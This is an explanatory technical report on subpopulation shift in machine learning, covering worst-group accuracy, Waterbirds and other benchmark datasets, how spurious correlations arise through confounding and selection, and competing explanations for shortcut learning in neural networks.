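# Subpopulation shift from spurious correlations and nuisance attributes: why training methods that help in one setting fail in others

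## What subpopulation shift is: groups, nuisance attributes and the worst group

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of different groups between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital may train a classifier on chest X-rays of mostly older patients and then use it in a new clinic for younger ones. X-rays from each age group look the same as before, but the proportion from each group has changed. Similarly, a comment filter may be trained on a forum where few people mention religion and then used on one where many do.

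A change in the mix of data hurts a model that is accurate on most of its data but inaccurate on a small part, because its average accuracy looks fine until that part grows. Much of the research concerns one cause of this weakness. A property of the input that should have no bearing on the answer, such as the background of a photograph, is correlated with the answer in the training data, and the model learns to rely on it. Researchers call the property a nuisance attribute and the association a spurious correlation. They have proposed many training methods to address the problem, but a method that works on one dataset often fails on another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran 20 methods on 12 datasets. The method with the largest gain on a dataset of bird photographs (about 20 percentage points on the weakest group) brought no gain on a dataset of sentence pairs.

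### Terms

Each example in a dataset consists of an input x, such as an image, and a label y, the right answer. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. The test distribution is the one that examples come from when the model is evaluated or used. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, and a model's risk on a distribution is its expected loss there.

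Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every example has the same weight in that sum, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of the examples gets 1 per cent of the total weight. This is reasonable if the test distribution equals the training distribution, but it doesn't protect against high error on that group if it makes up 30 per cent of the test data.

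Yang and colleagues describe every input as a combination of core features, which indicate the label whatever the data source, and attributes, whose frequency may vary between sources. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, the bill and feet are core features and the lake is an attribute. The division depends on the task, so the lake would be a core feature for a program that sorts landscapes.

A group is a subset of the data, and most of this literature forms one group for each pairing of a label with an attribute value. For example, if the label is one of two kinds of bird and the attribute is one of two kinds of background, there are four groups. Groups can also be demographic groups regardless of label, in which case doing as well as possible for the worst-off group is what fairness researchers call minimax fairness. If the groups are the labels themselves, the problem becomes the older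 one of rare classes. Everything below depends on how the groups are chosen.

### The mixture model

The standard definition treats the training distribution as a weighted sum of group distributions:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data, and $\beta_g$ is its share at test time. Each set of shares is nonnegative and sums to one. Subpopulation shift means that $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$ while every $P_g$ stays the same. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that $\beta$ is unknown at training time, which makes the problem hard in practice.

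Because the group distributions stay fixed, the risk of a model f on the test distribution is a weighted sum of its risks on the groups, $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$. The test risk minus the training risk is $\sum_g (\beta_g - \alpha_g) R_g(f)$. If the model has the same risk on every group, this difference is zero however the proportions change. A shift in proportions can therefore increase a model's risk only if that risk differs between groups, and larger differences allow a larger increase.

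*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) isolates the effect in a simulation that changes only the groups' proportions between training and testing. Two majority groups each made up 45 per cent of the training data and two minority groups 5 per cent each, while all four made up 25 per cent of the test data. TabPFN, a network pretrained for tabular data, averaged about 66 per cent across the four groups and about 31 per cent on the worst group.

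*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) explicitly assumes that each $P_g$ stays fixed. This holds in a simulation because the experimenter enforces it, but it is doubtful in a hospital. Recalibrating machine A, for example, may change the scans in the group "patients with pneumonia, scanned on machine A", and a method that handles every change in group proportions isn't guaranteed to handle that. Dividing the data into finer groups can sometimes turn a change within a group into a change in proportions between groups, but it leaves fewer examples in each.

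### From every possible mix to the worst group

Since β is unknown, a cautious aim is to pick the model with the lowest risk under its least favourable β. This only requires comparing a few numbers, even though there are infinitely many possible test distributions.

Take a fixed model f with group risks $R_1, \dots, R_m$. Its test risk is $\sum_g \beta_g R_g$, an average of those numbers with weights that sum to one. Replace every $R_g$ in the sum by the largest of them. The sum cannot go down, and it now equals that largest risk, because the weights sum to one. So no mix can produce a test risk above the risk of the worst group. One mix does reach it, namely the mix that consists of the worst group alone. Hence

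$$\sup_\beta \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \max_g R_g(f)$$

The equality holds for every f, so the model that minimises the left side also minimises the right. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, make the same argument in terms of linear programming. The test risk is linear in β, and a linear function on the set of possible mixes reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group has all the weight.

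Worst-group accuracy gives a floor that holds whatever the future mix of groups. If accuracy is at least 85 per cent on every group, it is at least 85 per cent on every mix of them. The worst case is a mix made up entirely of one group, which is unrealistic, since no one will run a bird classifier only on ducks in bamboo. Anyone who knows the future mix should therefore weight the groups to match it, and anyone who knows a range for it should guard against that range only. The least favourable mix in that range will usually contain several groups, so guarding against it is no longer equivalent to guarding against a single worst group. Sagawa and colleagues defend the restriction to mixtures of known groups on similar grounds, because guarding against every distribution within some distance of the training data can produce models optimised for implausible cases.

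### Waterbirds, worked through

The most common dataset in this field is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the resulting counts, which sum to 4,795. The accuracies in the last column are invented to show how the measures behave.

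| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% |

The average of the four accuracies, weighted by the training shares, is 96.9 per cent. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 60 per cent. Adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the four, is 83.5 per cent, which is what the model would score on test data with equal numbers from each group.

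Average accuracy barely reflects performance on the weakest group. If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 60 per cent to zero, the average weighted by the training mix would drop by 0.7 percentage points. A classifier that ignored the bird and predicted "waterbird" only when the background was water would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0 per cent, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

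Real models show gaps of this size. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds by ERM and measured accuracy of 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent on the worst group. Accuracy on the training images was essentially perfect in every group, so checking it would not have revealed the gap.

Average accuracies on Waterbirds need care when comparing papers, because three defensible averages for the same model can differ by as much as 13 points. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They then weighted the group results by the training shares to report an average. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds in the test set, where each waterbird group has 642 of the 5,794 images. The invented model above would therefore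 score 86.8 per cent on the unweighted test set, 96.9 with training weights and 83.5 adjusted.

### The other datasets that recur

Four other datasets also appear often. This report uses Sagawa and colleagues' group definitions for CelebA and MultiNLI, and Yang and colleagues' versions of CivilComments and CheXpert.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
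| CelebA | Is the celebrity in the photograph blond? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | Is the online comment toxic? | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | 148,304 | 1,003 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 |
| CheXpert | Is the chest X-ray free of any finding? | Race and gender combined | 167,093 | 506 |

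Ordinary training (ERM) also leaves a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, its accuracy on CelebA was 94.8 per cent on average and 41.1 per cent on the worst group. On MultiNLI, the figures were 82.5 and 65.7 per cent.

Such worst-group figures are computed from few examples. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, has 180 images in the test set, so sampling alone gives an accuracy near 41 per cent a standard error of almost four points. Taking the lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to make the worst group look a little worse than it is. A two-point difference between methods on CelebA is weak evidence unless it holds across many repeated runs, and even repeated runs do not remove the noise from the choice of test images.

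### Neighbouring kinds of shift

Statisticians usually classify changes between training and test data by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y changes. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but P(y | x) stays the same. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label, P(x | y), stays the same. Under concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input can have a different correct label.

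Subpopulation shift does not match any single category in this scheme, because it keeps the distribution within each group fixed and the groups can be defined by the label, an attribute or both. If the groups are the labels, it is label shift. The Waterbirds dataset is harder to classify. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) concludes that it probably shows both covariate shift and label shift. The proportion of waterbirds changes little, though, from 23.2 per cent of the training images to 22.2 per cent of the test images. The dataset also doesn't meet the strict definition of label shift, because waterbirds appear on land far more often in the test set.

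Whether the relation between input and label has changed depends on how much of the input one looks at. A person who sees the whole picture gives the same answer before and after the shift. For a model that sees only the background, the relation has changed a great deal, because waterbirds appear in 1.6 per cent of the images with a land background in the training set and 22.2 per cent in the test set. If the bird is so blurred that it could be either kind, the background is useful evidence, and how much weight it should get depends on the mix of groups.

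### How the term got its meaning

Researchers studied this kind of shift before they settled on a name for it. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) wrote of "group shifts". Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) used "subpopulation shift" in the title of *BREEDS*, but mainly for a more severe case, in which the test set contains only subpopulations absent from training. They merged the fine-grained classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broad ones such as "dog", then trained models on some breeds and tested them on others. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian. Most standard models lost more than 30 per cent in accuracy, while human annotators lost little. Santurkar and colleagues noted that earlier work had studied changes in the frequency of subpopulations, and presented testing on unseen subpopulations as a less explored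 form of the same shift.

The narrower sense became established with *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020; presented at a conference in 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications. *WILDS* separates two problems. In domain generalisation, the test data come from domains absent from training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training but in different proportions, and models are usually judged on the domain where they perform worst. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is less clear when a domain is present in training but very rare, and some of its datasets combine the two problems. In one, the task is to identify land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images but in the same regions of the world. A model scored 55.3 per cent on the Americas and 32.8 per cent on Africa.

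Yang and colleagues widened the term again in 2023. Their framework covers spurious correlations, rare attributes or classes, and attributes that never appear in training, as in BREEDS. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) credits WILDS with the categories and Yang and colleagues with the common framework, but defines the shift itself as a change in proportions. Kim and colleagues likewise require training and test data to consist of the same subpopulations.

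The mixture formula allows a group's training share $\alpha_g$ to be zero. The worst-group equivalence still holds mathematically in that case, but it does not help someone train a model, because a group with no training examples provides no loss to minimise. Subpopulation shift in the ordinary sense therefore requires at least a few training examples from every group, even if there are only 56, as with waterbirds on land.

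## How a nuisance attribute comes to predict the label, and why models use it

Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95 per cent correlation in Waterbirds and pasted birds onto backgrounds to produce it. In most datasets, such correlations arise without anyone choosing them. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes how confounding and selection can each make an attribute predict a label without any causal link between the two.

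### How the correlation gets into the data

Confounding means that a common cause influences both the attribute and the label. Suppose an online shop wants to predict whether customers will vote a product review helpful from its text, and the nuisance attribute is the review's sentiment. Book reviews may be more positive than clothing reviews, and book buyers may also be more likely to vote a review helpful. Positive wording then predicts helpful votes across the shop, although changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction.

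Selection means that an example enters the dataset only if it meets a condition that depends on both the attribute and the label. In Veitch and colleagues' example, the task is to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, the attribute is genre, and the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but perhaps only excellent horror films do. Suppose, for illustration, that half the films in each genre are excellent, and that every romantic comedy but only the excellent horror films get enough reviews. Then all the horror films in the dataset are excellent, compared with half the romantic comedies, even though genre and quality are unrelated among films in general.

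Selection that depends only on the label and attribute produces subpopulation shift in the strict sense. The 100-review rule changes how many films each group contributes but not the mix of films within a group, so dropping the rule changes only the group proportions. Confounding has the same effect if the inputs within each group don't depend on the common cause. When the common cause is product type, they do depend on it, because book reviews mention plots and shoe reviews mention sizes. If the shop starts selling more books, the text within the "positive and helpful" group changes as well as the group proportions.

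An attribute can also have a real effect on the label. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed, and therefore more helpful review. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst judge which dependencies count as spurious in a given application, and they show that the right training method depends on the causal structure.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. They also trained a neural network to recognise the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9 per cent of test images from Mount Sinai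 and NIH.

The hospital is a common cause here, because it determines which patients appear in the images, and its equipment and routines leave traces in the pixels. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling probably contributed too, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility.

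Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking the pooled test images from Mount Sinai and NIH by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Much of its pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

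To isolate the effect, the team built five training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
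| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. The gap of 0.26 between the two scores in the top row is too large to be due to chance.

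Traces of the hospital were also hard to remove from the images. The network had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but cropping it out would not have helped much. When the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent confidence. Training within one hospital doesn't necessarily prevent the problem either. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished images from inpatient wards and the emergency department without a single error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

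### Why using the attribute raises average accuracy

A simple model shows what a learner gains from such a correlation. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* represents each input by two features with Gaussian noise. The core feature's average depends on the label, and the nuisance feature's average depends on the attribute. m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly each feature separates its two classes. Each is the squared distance from a class average to the midpoint between the two class averages, divided by the noise variance.

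A linear classifier adds the two features, with weight t on the nuisance feature relative to the core feature. If it has no constant term, its accuracy on a group is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 \pm t\,m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + t^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The plus sign applies to bias-aligned examples, in which the attribute agrees with the label, and the minus sign to bias-conflicting ones. The numerator is the average score in favour of the right answer and the denominator is the noise in that score. The table gives the results for m₁ = m₂ = 2.

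| Weight t on the nuisance feature | Bias-aligned accuracy | Bias-conflicting accuracy | Average at a 95/5 mix | Average at a 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.55 | 97.3% | 71.1% | 96.0% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 73.9% |

At a 95/5 mix, giving both features equal weight raises average accuracy from 92.1 to 95.3 per cent but lowers accuracy on bias-conflicting examples to 50 per cent. Average accuracy is highest when the attribute's weight is about 0.55 times the other feature's, and accuracy on bias-conflicting examples is then still 21 points lower than if the classifier ignored the attribute. A method that minimises average loss is therefore working correctly when it learns to use the attribute. More data from the same mix will not change this, because these accuracies are calculated for the whole distribution and have no sampling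 error.

The correlation also does not need to be strong. A small increase in t from 0 raises average accuracy whenever more than half of the examples are bias-aligned, so some weight on the nuisance feature always helps. The size of the gain depends on the quality of the core feature. At m₁ = 16, the core feature alone is 99.997 per cent accurate, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

That limit matters because many of the standard datasets seem to be close to it. People can tell whether a bird is a waterbird from its body, and whether a celebrity is blond from the hair in the photograph. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call these perception tasks. A model could reach zero training loss on them with core features alone, and the background would add no information. Yet ordinary training leaves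 accuracy near 60 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds. This may be partly because a network extracts the core features imperfectly, so its m₁ is lower than a person's. The other explanations concern how networks learn.

### Why networks use a shortcut they could do without

Researchers often call a feature that a model uses in place of the core features a shortcut. One explanation for shortcuts is that networks learn to use the simplest features that predict the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly. Shuffling the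 photographs had no effect on their predictions, while shuffling the digits made the predictions useless. The photographs also predicted the label well, and a network trained on them alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was the worse predictor. A single straight cut along one coordinate separated the classes with 95 per cent accuracy. Each of the other coordinates allowed 100 per cent accuracy, but the classes alternated along it in seven bands. Small fully connected networks reached about 95 per cent on test data, and fell to 50 per cent when the simple coordinate was randomised. When Shah and colleagues removed that coordinate before training, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100 per cent, which shows that the easier feature had kept them from using predictors they were able to learn.

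These results come from data designed to produce them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic images because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the shortcuts in real photographs are simple in this sense. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can also hurt a group in balanced data with no obvious spurious correlation, if that group is more complex for the model to learn.

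In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that earlier work had often mixed: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They generated data from two features, made one more available by multiplying its scale, and compared the trained models with the statistically optimal classifier. In one setting, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times larger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, especially when they were deeper, while linear models showed little such bias.

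In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. A ResNet-18, a small standard image network, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than birds do. In images from Waterbirds, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

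Their theory supports the experiments less firmly than they suggest. They treat a very wide two-layer network as a kernel method (a model that predicts from similarities between inputs) and prove that availability makes no difference in a linear network but some difference in one with ReLU units, the most common nonlinearity. But the proof for ReLU relies on a quadratic approximation, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

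Availability and predictivity are also not always separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in trained models and found that availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label. The measure had problems on Waterbirds, because landbirds are the majority class and this imbalance acted as another shortcut. When a dataset contains several shortcuts, the measure can miss the ones that a network learns later.

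### Margins and the noise in rare examples

Other work studies the loss function, which for classification is usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy falls as the model gives the correct label a higher probability, but it never reaches zero. An example's margin is the model's score in favour of the correct label. When a linear boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

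*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a case in which the max-margin classifier ignores a spurious attribute. The data have one core coordinate, equal to the label, and one spurious coordinate that agrees with the label most of the time, so the inputs form four points, one per group. The classifier puts no weight on the spurious coordinate, however strong the correlation, because any weight would reduce the margin of the rare points, where the two coordinates disagree. So a spurious correlation and a max-margin learner do not by themselves explain the failures on real data.

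What the four points lack is variety within the groups. On handwritten digits and photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, probably because a larger sample includes harder cases. The rare groups contain few examples, so a classifier can fit them with small weights. It is then cheaper to put some weight on the spurious feature, which takes care of the majority, and to fit the minority separately than to fit everyone with core features. The authors call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the size needed to fit everyone, both with core features only. For a spurious feature with values of −1 and 1, the weight on it satisfies

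$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the background of an example with a margin of 1 then lowers the margin to −0.2 or less, so the model misclassifies the example. If r is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero. In a test with a real network, the researchers added a line to small photographs from CIFAR-10. The line's colour matched the class only in training, and a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the correlation no longer held.

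Puli and colleagues produce the same failure by adding noise coordinates to the four points. Of the 300 coordinates in each input, one equals the label, one is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time and has ten times the scale, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, and it classified all of them correctly but scored below 40 per cent on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. Accuracy was about 90 per cent on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent on the others.

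Because of the shortcut's scale, a weight of 0.1 on it moves the score as much as a weight of 1 on the core coordinate. The max-margin solution favours small weights, so it relies on the shortcut. The shortcut is wrong on roughly 100 training examples, and the model fits these by memorising their noise. In high dimensions the noise of one example hardly resembles that of another, so the weights that correct those 100 examples barely change the model's scores on the rest. On new data the memorised noise is useless, so the model has only the shortcut to rely on. Excess capacity, which earlier work had often blamed, cannot be the cause because the model has fewer weights than training examples. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that penalise margins above a threshold as well as below it, and they prove that in this setting a classifier with equal margins everywhere uses only the core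 coordinate.

### Early training and the learning rate

Training would reach the max-margin solution if it ran forever. Nagarajan and colleagues find a separate problem when training stops earlier, which they call a statistical skew. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so all examples influence the first steps about equally. These steps increase the weight on the spurious feature in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of examples that are bias-aligned. At a 95/5 mix, 2p − 1 is 0.9. Later steps undo this very slowly. Even in data without a geometric skew, the spurious feature's share of the score shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving the share left after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

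One experiment tested this in neural networks using two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same, but networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature.

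More recent work suggests that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, strongly affects how much a model relies on a spurious correlation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on datasets including Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit matches its class in all but 2.5 per cent of the training images. ResNet-18 models trained at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25 all fitted their training data completely, but their accuracy on test images without this correlation ranged from 68.3 to 91.5 per cent. Larger rates generally did better.

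In their explanation, the network predicts mainly from colour early in training, and large steps quickly inflate its scores, so it becomes confidently wrong on bias-conflicting images. Suppose there are two classes and the network favours the one associated with the colour by a score gap of 1. Cross-entropy is then about 4 times as large on a bias-conflicting image as on a bias-aligned one, and the rare bias-conflicting images account for about 10 per cent of the total loss. At a gap of 5, the ratio is about 750 and their share is 95 per cent, so they dominate the updates as if they had been given more weight. In support, Barsbey and colleagues show that the peak share of the loss from bias-conflicting images during training strongly predicts final accuracy. This evidence is correlational, since they did not manipulate the share directly.

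### Where the explanations disagree

The findings conflict most sharply on linear models. Hermann and colleagues find them almost unbiased even when the shortcut has a much larger scale, whereas Puli and colleagues prove that a large scale leads a linear model to depend more on the shortcut than on a perfect core feature. The difference probably lies in the data. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, both features are noisy and the classes overlap. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights then has a single best solution, and multiplying a feature by ten divides its weight by ten. In Puli and colleagues' data, a boundary separates the classes perfectly, so many solutions fit, and the preference for small weights determines which one the model learns. Scale should therefore matter to a linear model mainly when the model can fit its training data perfectly.

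Shah and colleagues also disagree with Puli and colleagues about margins. In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, a classifier that combined the simple and complex features would have had a larger margin than the one the networks learned, so the preference for simplicity reduced the margin. Puli and colleagues argue that models rely on the nuisance attribute because training favours a large margin. Their proof covers only linear models, though, and the larger margin in Shah and colleagues' data requires a nonlinear boundary, so both can be right in their own settings. A loss that equalises margins is well motivated in the linear case, but less so where a network never learns the complex feature.

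The explanations also imply different remedies. If the cause is a geometric skew, copying rare examples has no effect in the long run, because the max-margin solution depends on which points are in the training set, not on how often each occurs. Reweighting loses its effect in large networks that fit all their training data for the same reason. If the cause is a statistical skew, copying rare examples helps directly. Collecting new data with the same mix should have no effect in the Gaussian model, where the attribute carries real information about the label. It may help in Puli and colleagues' setting, because their theorem requires the number of dimensions to be large relative to the number of rare examples.

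Puli and colleagues conjectured that large learning rates help by bringing the model closer to equal margins, which would make the average losses on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples more similar. Barsbey and colleagues tested this directly on two datasets and found that large learning rates made the losses less similar, though only slightly on Colored MNIST. On the other dataset, in which each image pairs a dim digit with a brighter one, the average loss on bias-aligned examples was about 1 per cent of that on bias-conflicting examples at a low learning rate and less than 0.001 per cent at a high one.

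It is less clear how far this carries over to natural images. For a pretrained transformer on CelebA, changing the learning rate moved worst-group accuracy only between 40.9 and 48.2 per cent. But on Colored MNIST the range was 23 points for the ResNet-18 and about 31 for the larger ResNet-50. Those ranges are as large as many of the gains papers report for new training methods, so a method that beats ordinary training at a single small learning rate may do so because the baseline was poorly tuned.

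## Four kinds of shift that go by the same name

The explanations above all concern an attribute that is correlated with the label. Some researchers use the term "subpopulation shift" to mean only that situation. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), for example, defines it by the presence of spurious features and includes CivilComments as a case. Yang and colleagues use the term for four situations, and they do not class CivilComments as a spurious correlation. They attribute its difficulty to the rarity of toxic comments and of mentions of some identities. This matters in practice because a method that removes a correlation may do nothing about rarity.

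### A formula with three terms

Yang and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to an input x made up of core features and attributes a:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The core-feature term compares how common these core features are within class y with how common they are overall. The attribute term makes the same comparison for the attributes, among inputs with the same core features. The class term is the fraction of the data with label y. This decomposition comes from *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), which studied datasets with many rare classes. Yang and colleagues assume that core features indicate the label equally well in training and in use. Under this assumption, problems come from the attribute and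 class terms.

Waterbirds shows how those two terms combine. Dividing the formula for "waterbird" by the formula for "landbird" cancels both denominators and leaves the odds. Suppose that the background depends on the kind of bird but not on the individual bird's appearance. For a picture with a land background, the training counts then give

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid x)}{P(\text{landbird} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{waterbird})}{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid \text{landbird})} \times \frac{1}{18.9} \times \frac{1}{3.3}$$

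A land background makes a waterbird 18.9 times less likely, and the shortage of waterbirds makes it another 3.3 times less likely. For the best classifier on the training data to predict "waterbird", the bill and feet must favour that label by more than 62 to 1. If the four groups were equal in size, any ratio above 1 to 1 would be enough. For a landbird on water, the shortage of waterbirds partly offsets the effect of the background, so the bird's features need to favour "landbird" by only 5.7 to 1.

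The formula describes probabilities in the training data, and a network may not learn those probabilities. If the core features determine the label, the attribute term equals 1 for the correct label, so the formula alone doesn't explain why networks misclassify clearly visible birds.

### What goes wrong in each kind

In a spurious correlation, an attribute value is much more common in one class than among similar inputs in general. The attribute term for that class rises above 1, and the model predicts the class too readily when the attribute is present. In Tang and colleagues' example, fields appear behind tractors so often that the model mistakes a harvester in a field for a tractor. Balancing the groups until attribute and label are independent sets the term to 1, at least in principle, as does using features that exclude the attribute.

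Class imbalance distorts P(y), so the model predicts common classes too often. This is the easiest distortion to correct because the correction needs only the class counts. The standard method, logit adjustment, divides the predicted probabilities by the class frequencies in the training data. On Waterbirds, a model shown a waterbird on land must find the bird's appearance 62 times more likely for a waterbird than for a landbird before it predicts "waterbird". Logit adjustment would reduce that factor only to 19, because the correlation between bird and background remains.

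Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are rare in training. A rare value doesn't lower the attribute term if it is equally rare in every class. If 2 per cent of cats and 2 per cent of dogs appear in snow, the term's numerator and denominator shrink together, and snow is evidence for neither animal. Yang and colleagues argue that a rare value lowers the term and with it the model's confidence, but they also note that an attribute independent of the label leaves the term at 1. Tang and colleagues' example, a dove with brown feathers, works only because brown is rarer among doves than among other feathered classes, which is a correlation with the label.

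Pure attribute imbalance more plausibly does harm because the model sees too few examples of some attributes. A model that has seen few animals in snow has had little chance to learn what they look like there, and shifting the scores between classes can't fix that. More examples, altered copies of existing ones or better pretrained features might help. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that performance under attribute imbalance improved with changes to how the features were trained, but not with rebalancing the classifier.

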